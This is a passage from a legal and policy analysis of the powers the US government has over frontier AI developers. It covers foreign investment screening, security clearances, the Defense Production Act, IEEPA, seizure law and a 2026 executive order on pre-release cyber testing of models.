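The punishment did not achieve its original purpose, because Anthropic kept both restrictions. Its valuation also rose while the case was under way. The government could stop its own purchases but could not direct the company, partly because it never managed to cut off Anthropic's commercial customers. Even if Anthropic had fully complied, the Pentagon would have controlled only the terms of military use. Neither procurement law would have let it decide what Anthropic trained or released to the public.

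The effect on other developers may be larger, but it is harder to observe. Since January, every company that wants to sell AI to the Pentagon has had to consider the "any lawful use" clause, and since March each has known what happened to the company that refused it. Some may accept the clause because they agree that the military should decide, and others because they fear a designation, but their contracts would look the same.

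## Who may own, fund and work for a developer

The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic but could not stop its other customers from buying. The US government also has some power over developers' funding and staff. It can keep foreign investors out of American companies, limit American investment in Chinese ones, take shares itself, and decide who may see government secrets.

### How the government screens foreign investors

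The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign deals for risks to national security. Several government departments sit on it, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes three kinds of deal that it can review:

- Deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business.
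- Some purchases and leases of real estate, for example near a military base.
- Some investments without control in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

A foreign investor can have control of a company without owning a majority of its shares. *Control*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term to include power over important matters through a dominant minority holding, board seats, a special share or a contract.

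Investments without control matter most for AI, since few frontier developers are for sale but all need capital. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment*, the committee can review such an investment, of any size, if it gives the foreign investor access to important non-public technical information, a board seat or the right to observe board meetings, or a say in decisions about sensitive technology, data or infrastructure beyond voting its shares. The committee can't review an investment that gives the investor none of these rights and no control, even if the investor pays billions of dollars. Some investors from close allies are exempt from the rules on investments without control.

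Telling CFIUS about a deal is usually voluntary, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* requires the parties to file in two situations, normally at least 30 days before closing. The first is when a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in the American company. *Substantial interest*, in the same code, sets these thresholds. The second is when the American company makes a critical technology that it would need a US licence to export to the investor.

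Investors often file with CFIUS when they don't have to, because it can review an unreported deal even years after the deal closes but normally can't reopen one it has cleared. A full case can take 45 days of review and another 45 of investigation, after which the President has 15 days to decide.

CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, such as requiring the investor to give up a board seat or keep its staff away from technical work. If conditions are not enough, the committee can refer the deal to the President, who can block it or order the investor to sell. Before doing either, the President must find credible evidence of a threat to national security and conclude that most other laws don't deal with it adequately.

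The government tested this power on Jupiter Systems, an American company whose video-display equipment goes into military systems. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter in 2020 without telling CFIUS. The committee asked for a filing in 2024, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter. Suirui had not done so by February 2026, so the Justice Department sued, the first time it had asked a court to enforce such an order. In May the judge appointed a receiver for Jupiter.

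Both sides in the lawsuit accepted that courts cannot review the President's finding of a threat. The judge let Suirui argue that the process had been unfair, but found that the company had received enough of the evidence to answer it. The President's legal power is therefore very strong, but the government took almost six years to remove Suirui from control. An investor with access to a frontier developer's research could learn all it wanted in far less time.

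### A state fund that wants a board observer

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government offers to buy 4% of an American frontier developer and wants to send a nonvoting observer to its board meetings.

The fund would not control the company, but the observer's seat alone makes this a covered investment if the developer counts as a sensitive business, which it probably does. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* includes in that category companies that hold sensitive personal data on Americans that others could exploit in a way that threatens national security, and a popular chatbot collects a great deal of private information. CFIUS could therefore review the deal.

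Filing would probably be voluntary, because 4% is far below the 25% threshold for state-backed investors. The rule on critical technology depends on export controls, and BIS formally dropped its control on model weights in November 2026. The parties would still have to file if the developer made another technology that needed an export licence for the fund's country.

Whether a deal requires a filing could change overnight. Critical technologies include emerging technologies that the Commerce Department controls under the Export Control Reform Act, and Commerce cited its power over emerging technologies when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A foreign fund that signed such a deal with Anthropic during the 18 days of restrictions would arguably have had to file, while the same deal signed a week before they began might not have required a filing.

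The fund's lawyers would probably advise it to file anyway, to stop a later president from unwinding the deal. CFIUS might then clear the investment, ask the observer to leave when the board discusses unreleased models, or insist that the fund give up the seat. The table shows how the result depends on what the fund gets for its money, assuming the developer is a sensitive business with no export-controlled technology.

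| What the state fund gets | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of the shares and no special rights | Normally no | No |
| 4% and a board observer | Yes | No |
| 4% and access to unpublished research | Yes | No |
| 30% of the votes and a board seat | Yes | Yes |

If the fund drops its request for an observer and asks for no technical information, it can usually keep the whole 4% without a review. It may still have influence, because a company that hopes to raise money from the fund again has a reason to please it. CFIUS's tests for small stakes depend on formal rights, so they don't cover that kind of influence.

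### Gulf investors in American developers

The most important investor of this kind is MGX, an investment fund that belongs to Abu Dhabi. It invested in three competing American developers in the first five months of 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Developer | Total raised from all investors | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
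| January | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | Joint lead |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | Joint lead |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | Participant |

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had made about $20 billion on Anthropic by the time the company's shares began trading in November. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticises Anthropic for warning about AI in the hands of repressive governments while one of them owns part of the company.

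It is not publicly known whether CFIUS examined any of MGX's investments, because the committee keeps its cases confidential. If MGX took no special rights, the committee may have had nothing to review. At least one Gulf investor in American AI has had to sell its shares, though its investment was much smaller. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Biden administration had forced a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman.

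Blocking a Gulf investor such as MGX would hurt a leading developer less than its reported losses suggest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's share-sale documents that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Most of its $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting effect of the rise in its own value, and more cash came in than went out. Anthropic could have managed without MGX for some time. It may find this harder later because of its computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

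Screening also matters less now that Anthropic is publicly listed. Any foreign fund can buy its shares on Nasdaq, and CFIUS will normally have no authority over the purchase if the fund gets only the rights of an ordinary small shareholder.

### Limits on American investment in Chinese AI

The United States also restricts outbound investment. In August 2023 President Biden issued an order declaring an emergency over certain countries' progress in sensitive technologies, and Treasury turned the order into a rule that took effect on January 2, 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *codifying the outbound investment security program* (2026). The rule covers investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

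The rule bans some investments by Americans and requires them to tell Treasury about others after closing, as Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) explains. For AI, the distinction depends partly on training compute. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and they must report investments in those working on models above 10²³. A lower threshold applies to models trained mainly on biological data, and the rule bans investment in AI designed for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use regardless of compute. The ban therefore covers the leading Chinese developers fairly well, since its 10²⁵ threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law.

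In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the COINS Act, which extends it to more countries and technologies. Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to write the new rules, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Only Congress can repeal the act, whereas a future president could have revoked Biden's order alone.

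There is an early example of how hard the rule can be to apply. In 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. Semafor reported that Treasury had questioned the investment. Benchmark's lawyers had apparently concluded that the rule did not apply, partly because Manus built its product on other companies' models and did not train its own. If that is right, the rule has a gap, because a company can do advanced work on agents without ever reaching a threshold for training. (China, which has its own controls on foreign takeovers, later reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus.)

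A second gap is the exemption for shares that already trade on a stock exchange. An American fund generally can't buy into a leading Chinese developer privately, but it may be able to buy the same company's shares once they trade in Hong Kong. This matters more as Chinese developers turn to public markets for money. There is still a case for the exemption, because the rule was partly meant to stop Americans from giving Chinese companies advice, contacts and credibility, which buyers of listed shares rarely provide. China's own government and investors could probably replace the American money.

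### The US government as a shareholder

The US government can also gain a lasting role in a company as a condition of approving a foreign deal. In June 2025 Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel, a purchase that an earlier presidential order had prohibited. Dechert reports that the conditions included a security agreement and a perpetual "golden share" for the government. The government paid nothing for the share, which lets it veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters or shifting production abroad.

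Two months later the government took a stake of almost 10% in Intel, the American chipmaker. It paid with about $8.9 billion in federal grants that it had awarded but not yet handed over. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign two weeks before the deal, so Intel was negotiating under pressure. Yet the terms gave the government little formal power. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

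On June 5, 2026, Trump said that the government might also take stakes in AI developers like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a few days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," Trump told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Officials were reportedly already in talks about a stake in OpenAI but had not settled the details (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*).

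In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. His idea was that each of the leading AI companies would contribute 5% to American public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

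Trump's position in the autumn was still vague. In an interview with TIME on September 28, he ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also reports his claim that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, which suggests he sees a stake mainly as an investment.

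### What 5% would let a government decide

A 5% stake would give the government almost no say in what a developer does. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, and other shareholders can't simply vote the board out. At Anthropic, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. A trust Anthropic created to protect its public mission takes over only when enough founders have left. Companies don't normally ask shareholders to vote on releases, so the government would rarely get to vote its 5% against a dangerous one.

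A stake would bring some smaller legal rights. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with 2% of the shares can sue if the directors fail to, and any shareholder with a proper reason can ask to inspect some company records. These rights could help a government find out about past decisions, but they are much too slow to stop a launch.

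The stake would probably affect the government more than the company. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) points to the conflict of interest. A 5% stake in Anthropic, for example, would have been worth $45 billion at the $900 billion valuation the company was seeking in the spring of 2026. An official who delayed one of its models would then reduce the value of a large public asset. Altman's plan for all the companies to contribute would give the government less reason to favour one over another, but the same reason to be lenient with all of them. People who want the public to share in the profits could reasonably accept that conflict, but a stake on these terms seems unlikely to make AI safer.

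A golden share could give the government real control, for example through a veto over publishing a model's weights or selling the company's research to foreigners. The government could most obviously demand one when a foreign takeover needs its approval, as it did with U.S. Steel, but no leading American developer faces such a takeover. Otherwise the company would have to agree to the share or Congress would have to require it, unless a president could use emergency powers to take over the company.

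### Security clearances for staff and companies

The US government has more discretion over access to its own secrets. An employee who needs classified information must hold a security clearance, such as Secret or Top Secret. A government agency or an approved contractor must sponsor the application, and investigators then examine the applicant's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts. With rare exceptions, only American citizens qualify, which excludes many of the foreign researchers that developers rely on.

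Courts give officials great freedom in deciding who gets a security clearance. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a Navy base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because he could not do the job without one. He appealed to the board that hears federal workers' complaints. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper steps, but not whether Egan was really a risk. It held that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that the executive branch should judge such risks.

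*Egan* does not clearly prevent people from arguing in court that the government took away a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, such as punishing speech. But such a case takes time, and the employee can't do classified work while it continues.

A president can also use clearances against a company. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne had said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. Officials can easily suspend the clearances of a company's staff, but cleared staff may be only a small part of a technology company.

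No leading AI developer appears to have published how many of its staff hold security clearances, and the government does not release figures by company. Most employees probably do not need one, because the law does not require a clearance to train a frontier model, read its weights or decide when to release it.

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. Its senior managers must normally qualify for personal clearances, and officials check whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. If foreigners do, the company may have to sign an agreement to limit their influence. The mildest agreements let a foreign shareholder keep a board seat but restrict what it can learn. Under the strictest, known as proxy agreements and voting trusts, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to cleared Americans and has very little say in how the company is run.

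These rules give a developer a reason to refuse terms that CFIUS would never get to review. Anthropic, for example, would risk its Top Secret clearance if it gave a foreign government's fund a seat on its board. But this incentive lasts only while the company wants classified contracts, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic has made those contracts less valuable to it.

Clearances also protect only classified information. The executive order on classification lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes research a company funds itself. An official therefore could not classify a company's new training method just because it seemed too dangerous to publish. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts even when private citizens work it out themselves.

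### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government silence private inventors, but only those who apply for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, and many covered inventions the government had paid for.

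A secrecy order could stop a developer from disclosing a new chip design or training method. The inventor can claim compensation, but can't publish the invention or tell investors about it without permission. No order against a frontier developer is publicly known, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

The act has little practical effect on AI developers because they can avoid it by not applying for patents. A patent requires the inventor to explain the invention to the public, which a company that wants to keep a training method from its competitors would rather not do. Companies would not normally try to patent model weights. An order comes too late if researchers have already published the method. Even a successful order controls only disclosure, so the company could generally still use the method to train its own models.

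### A developer that needs no permission

If an American developer raised all its money from American investors, did no classified work and applied for no patents, CFIUS would have no deal to review, the government would have no clearances to withdraw, and the patent office would have nothing to keep secret. None of these powers would apply, however dangerous the model the company trained. The government could buy shares if the company agreed to sell them, but it would still have to persuade the people who control the votes.

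Real developers are more exposed than this, but mostly through choices they could reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted money from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic sought a facility clearance because it wanted government work. Restrictions on foreign investors and uncleared staff can keep a rival state from learning a developer's secrets, as Congress designed most of them to do. American officials learn very little from these restrictions about what the developer is building, and gain no authority over what it trains or releases. The government would need a different kind of law to command an unwilling American company.

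## Emergency powers to command a company

Export licences, contracts and investment reviews let American officials withhold something a developer wants. Under emergency laws, they can also order a company to act. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies fill defence orders, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners. A president might also try to take over a developer. The government has made very little use of these powers on the companies that train frontier models.

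| Power | Use on frontier developers, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demanding information under the Defense Production Act | Used, from January 2024 to January 2025 |
| Priority orders under the same act | No known use on a frontier developer, though common with other defence suppliers |
| Compelled contracts and allocation under the same act | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
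| IEEPA | Used to limit American investment in Chinese developers, but not to command an American one |
| Seizure or nationalisation | Only discussed |

### The Defense Production Act and its expiry date

The act contained seven sets of powers when Congress passed it early in the Korean War. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Of the three that remain, Title I lets a president command companies. Title III lets the government offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, so the government could use it to pay a developer to build a military model, but not to force one to. Title VII includes the power to collect information, which the Biden administration used to impose its reporting duty.

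Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. A stopgap budget law moved the next expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On December 3, Senate leaders were still negotiating a package of year-end bills, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The act is therefore in force, but only until December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

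A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The limit looks modest, since a president can declare a national emergency without congressional approval.

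### What Title I could make a developer do

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government put its order ahead of a company's other orders. If Google's computers were too busy to serve everyone, for example, a priority order could make Google serve the Pentagon first. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). The government gets the same product as other customers, but sooner. Unless the Commerce Department overrides these defaults, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale.

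Under Title I, a president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate" materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. The US government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. It has barely used the power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose research Rozenshtein cites. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests that allocation might suit an emergency better than ordinary times.

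Allocation is also the only part of the act that might stop a training run. Commerce's regulations let officials tell a company to refrain from certain actions, and give halting production of an item as an example. A president could forbid a developer to use its data centres for a particular run, or could order cloud providers to give so much computing power to defence work that too little remained for training. The second approach would be more like rationing aluminium.

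Either order would have to promote the national defence. Congress wrote the act mainly to get the military more of what it needs, so a judge might doubt that it lets the government stop a company from making something. The government could reply that the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a dangerous model might damage. This argument is reasonable, but no president has made it about AI.

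It is also unclear whether the act lets the government order a developer to hand over model weights. The act's definition of "materials" covers products and technical information related to their use, and the government could argue that this includes weights. But a developer that sells only access to its model has never offered the weights for sale. The power to requisition property would have suited such an order much better, but it has lapsed. The government may not need its own copy if it can order the developer to run the model on a classified system.

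Here is a rough assessment of what each part of the act could achieve:

| Power | Supply a model | Change safeguards | Hand over weights | Stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Yes, if the developer already sells it | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only indirectly, by using up computing power |
| Compelled contracts and allocation | Probably | Arguable for terms of use, doubtful for retraining | Arguable | Possible on paper |
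| Information-gathering | No | No | Perhaps inspection, but not use | No |

Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would presumably take the prison term seriously.

### The threat against Anthropic

Reports differed on what Hegseth wanted when he threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would use Anthropic's software whether or not the company agreed. Axios, as quoted in Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026), reported that the act would "force the company to tailor its model to the military's needs".

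If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that the product was the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government, which seems right because it expressly covers conditions.

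An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, since the retrained model would look like a new product. Some agencies believe they can order companies to make things they do not normally make. Baker thinks Congress needed to grant that power clearly and did not. The government has one textual argument, because the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

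Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in one of those cases refused to give the government power "that Congress chose not to confer". The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets presidents compel companies, while the FBI relied on a general law about court orders.

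Anthropic would most likely have complied with a formal order under protest and asked a court to suspend it within days. It never had to, as the administration had apparently dropped the threat by February 27 in favour of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had warned that using the act against American companies would destroy the cross-party support it depends on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

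Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want without using a power, because it might be available to them. In this case, Anthropic refused despite Hegseth's threat. The threat may have influenced other developers negotiating with the Pentagon, but several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before he made it.

### IEEPA and its exception for information

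IEEPA lets a president block or restrict certain foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). President Biden used it in 2023 to limit American investment in Chinese AI. A president could also use it to forbid an American developer to take money from a named foreign fund.

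IEEPA's power to "direct and compel" applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A president could cite the shares that Abu Dhabi's MGX owns in OpenAI and Anthropic, but this would be a weak basis for orders about the companies' models, because a shareholder does not ordinarily own a company's assets. IEEPA offers no obvious way to stop Americans from training a model in Texas.

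Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate imports or exports of "informational materials", which include publications, films and news feeds in any format. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, partly because of this limit. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

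A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials, as Legion LegalTech did in its suit over Fable 5. But the Treasury has long held that the exception for such materials covers only works that already exist, and a chatbot writes its answers to order. Published weights already exist, and anyone can download them as they would a film. But weights also work as software, and the exception does not protect materials under export controls imposed for certain reasons, such as preventing the spread of weapons. No court has decided how the exception applies to model weights.

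### The tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). President Trump had used the act to impose tariffs of up to 145% on some Chinese goods and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners (ASIL). IEEPA lets presidents "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Court held that the power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

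The ruling would not help a developer much against an IEEPA order to stop serving Chinese customers, because the act is meant to block foreign transactions. It could help more against the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein connects the ruling to the "major questions doctrine", under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that an old law gives the government a vast new power. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that Congress never clearly gave the Pentagon power to rewrite a model's values.

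However, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine, while the other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, according to TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs*. The Defense Production Act is also explicit about compelling companies, so an argument based on the doctrine would work best against unusual demands like retraining.

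### Seizing a company and paying for it

The main limit on seizing a company without a statute comes from a 1952 dispute over steel. That April, with a strike about to interrupt supplies during the Korean War, President Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief to order the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills for the government.

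In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Truman needed authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to seize the country's steel mills, and had neither. Later courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed.

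A president who seized OpenAI citing only national security would probably lose on this reasoning. A president who cited the Defense Production Act would have a better chance, but OpenAI could point out that Congress let the act's requisition power lapse the year after *Youngstown*. A 1948 law still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but Congress had factories and mines in mind, and a court probably would not extend the law to a developer's research.

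The Court decided *Youngstown* exceptionally fast, within eight weeks of Truman's order, but that might still be too slow for an AI developer. The government could return a steel mill in much the same condition, but officials who held a developer's computers for eight weeks could copy the model weights. A judge could order them to delete the copies but would have to trust that they had done so.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" even when it lawfully takes private property for public use. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover losses from running a coal mine it had taken over in 1943 to end a strike. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can also count as property. The government might therefore owe a developer a great deal for its weights even if the developer kept a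 copy.

Buying a whole developer at market value would be very expensive. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion for the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $900 billion, about thirty times as much. The Constitution does not require the government to pay in advance, so a president could act first and leave a later Congress to pay.

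Regulation short of seizure can also require compensation if it goes too far. Courts usually consider how much value the owner loses, what investors could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. A brief halt to one training run would probably not require compensation. A permanent ban on a company's only product might, although the government would argue that nobody has a right to profit from something dangerous.

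### Free speech claims about code and models

Developers could also rely on the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against publishing code that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the code did. Model weights are closer to the DVD code, since people download them mainly to run the model and hardly anyone reads the numbers to learn the author's ideas.

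The law on model output is less settled. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

A developer's free speech claim would probably be strongest against an order to retrain its model. Anthropic chose to train Claude to refuse certain requests, and an order to remove those refusals would arguably make the company express values it rejects. An order to pause a training run because the model might be able to hack power grids has much less to do with expression. The First Amendment may therefore protect developers more against orders to remove safeguards than against orders to pause dangerous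 training runs.

### Soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, predict that the US government will gain control of AI developers without owning them. They expect it to combine partial measures, such as export rules, security requirements and oversight of research, and to add more as its security concerns grow. This would gradually blur the line between regulation and nationalisation. They think these measures would meet the government's security needs in nearly all scenarios, leaving full nationalisation as a last resort. They do not recommend this approach.

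The main reason *Soft Nationalization* gives is that the usual comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb under government control, is unrealistic. It counted more than $1 trillion of private funding in the AI industry in 2024. A government that took over the whole industry would have to pay for it and run it, even though its security concerns might involve only a few uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and weapons. Compensation law strengthens this argument, because a government has to pay to take a company but can often restrict one without compensation.

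The events of 2026 partly support them. Anthropic's June settlement with the Commerce Department is probably the best evidence, since officials used one export rule to get much wider cooperation. The Pentagon dispute is evidence against them, because Anthropic kept both of its restrictions.

A more basic problem with adding measures together is that powers to stop a company from selling abroad, however many there are, don't let a government make it train a safer model. Cheng and Katzke's account also works best if the government knows what it wants and its agencies cooperate, and they did not cooperate over Anthropic.

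R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* objects to soft nationalisation on principle. It puts equity stakes and "partnerships" in the same category as outright ownership, because all of them assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. It argues that the history of government control over communications technology shows how such control endangers competition and innovation. This is a serious objection to a permanent partnership that protects a few favoured companies, but it is less convincing against a narrow power to halt a dangerous model, which could leave the rest of the market alone.

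The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the outcome depends on how governments perceive the risks and on whether AI capabilities leap forward. Cheng and Katzke's prediction is least likely to hold if the leap is sudden, because officials would have no time to add measures one at a time. To stop a purely domestic training run, they would then have to rely on a doubtful reading of the Defense Production Act, ask Congress for a new law, or persuade the company to stop.

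## Informal pressure and voluntary agreements

Officials without clear legal authority to stop a company can still ask it to stop. Informal pressure consists of requests, warnings and threats that change a company's conduct without a binding order. In 2026 the Trump administration based its review of new frontier models on such requests, and it describes the whole arrangement as voluntary.

One way to check whether an agreement is voluntary is to ask what happens to a developer that refuses. The agreement is voluntary if refusing leaves the developer no worse off than if officials had never asked, even if it agreed mainly to please the government. If officials would respond to a refusal by using some other power against the developer, the agreement is much closer to an order. Officials seldom state the consequences of refusing, so the developer has to guess them, and outsiders have to guess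 what the developer expected.

### Promises and testing agreements before 2026

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to promise that they would test their systems' safety and security before release. There was no penalty for breaking the promises, but they became a first step towards regulation when Biden ordered mandatory reporting three months later. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) describes Trump's June 2026 order as a continuation of the 2023 approach, with more emphasis on cybersecurity.

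OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave government testers access to each company's major new models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results. The department's testing body, CAISI, now runs these tests. Many of the other leading developers agreed to similar testing in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

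The 2024 agreements seem largely voluntary, since Google and Meta did not sign at the time and were not punished. The agreements also stayed in place after mandatory reporting ended. A company may well want this kind of testing, because government experts know things about weapons and foreign hackers that its own staff don't.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and its exceptional hacking abilities. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review with four steps:

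1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
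4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30 days were a compromise. A draft that the White House rejected in May allowed 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

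Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date for public release, though press reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. A developer that gave the government a model on March 1, 2027 could pass it to trusted partners on March 31. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners have the model to themselves. According to the article, the government and a cooperative developer could keep a model within this circle indefinitely.

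The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify, because the test is classified. As the order is worded, the test also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might not count as covered.

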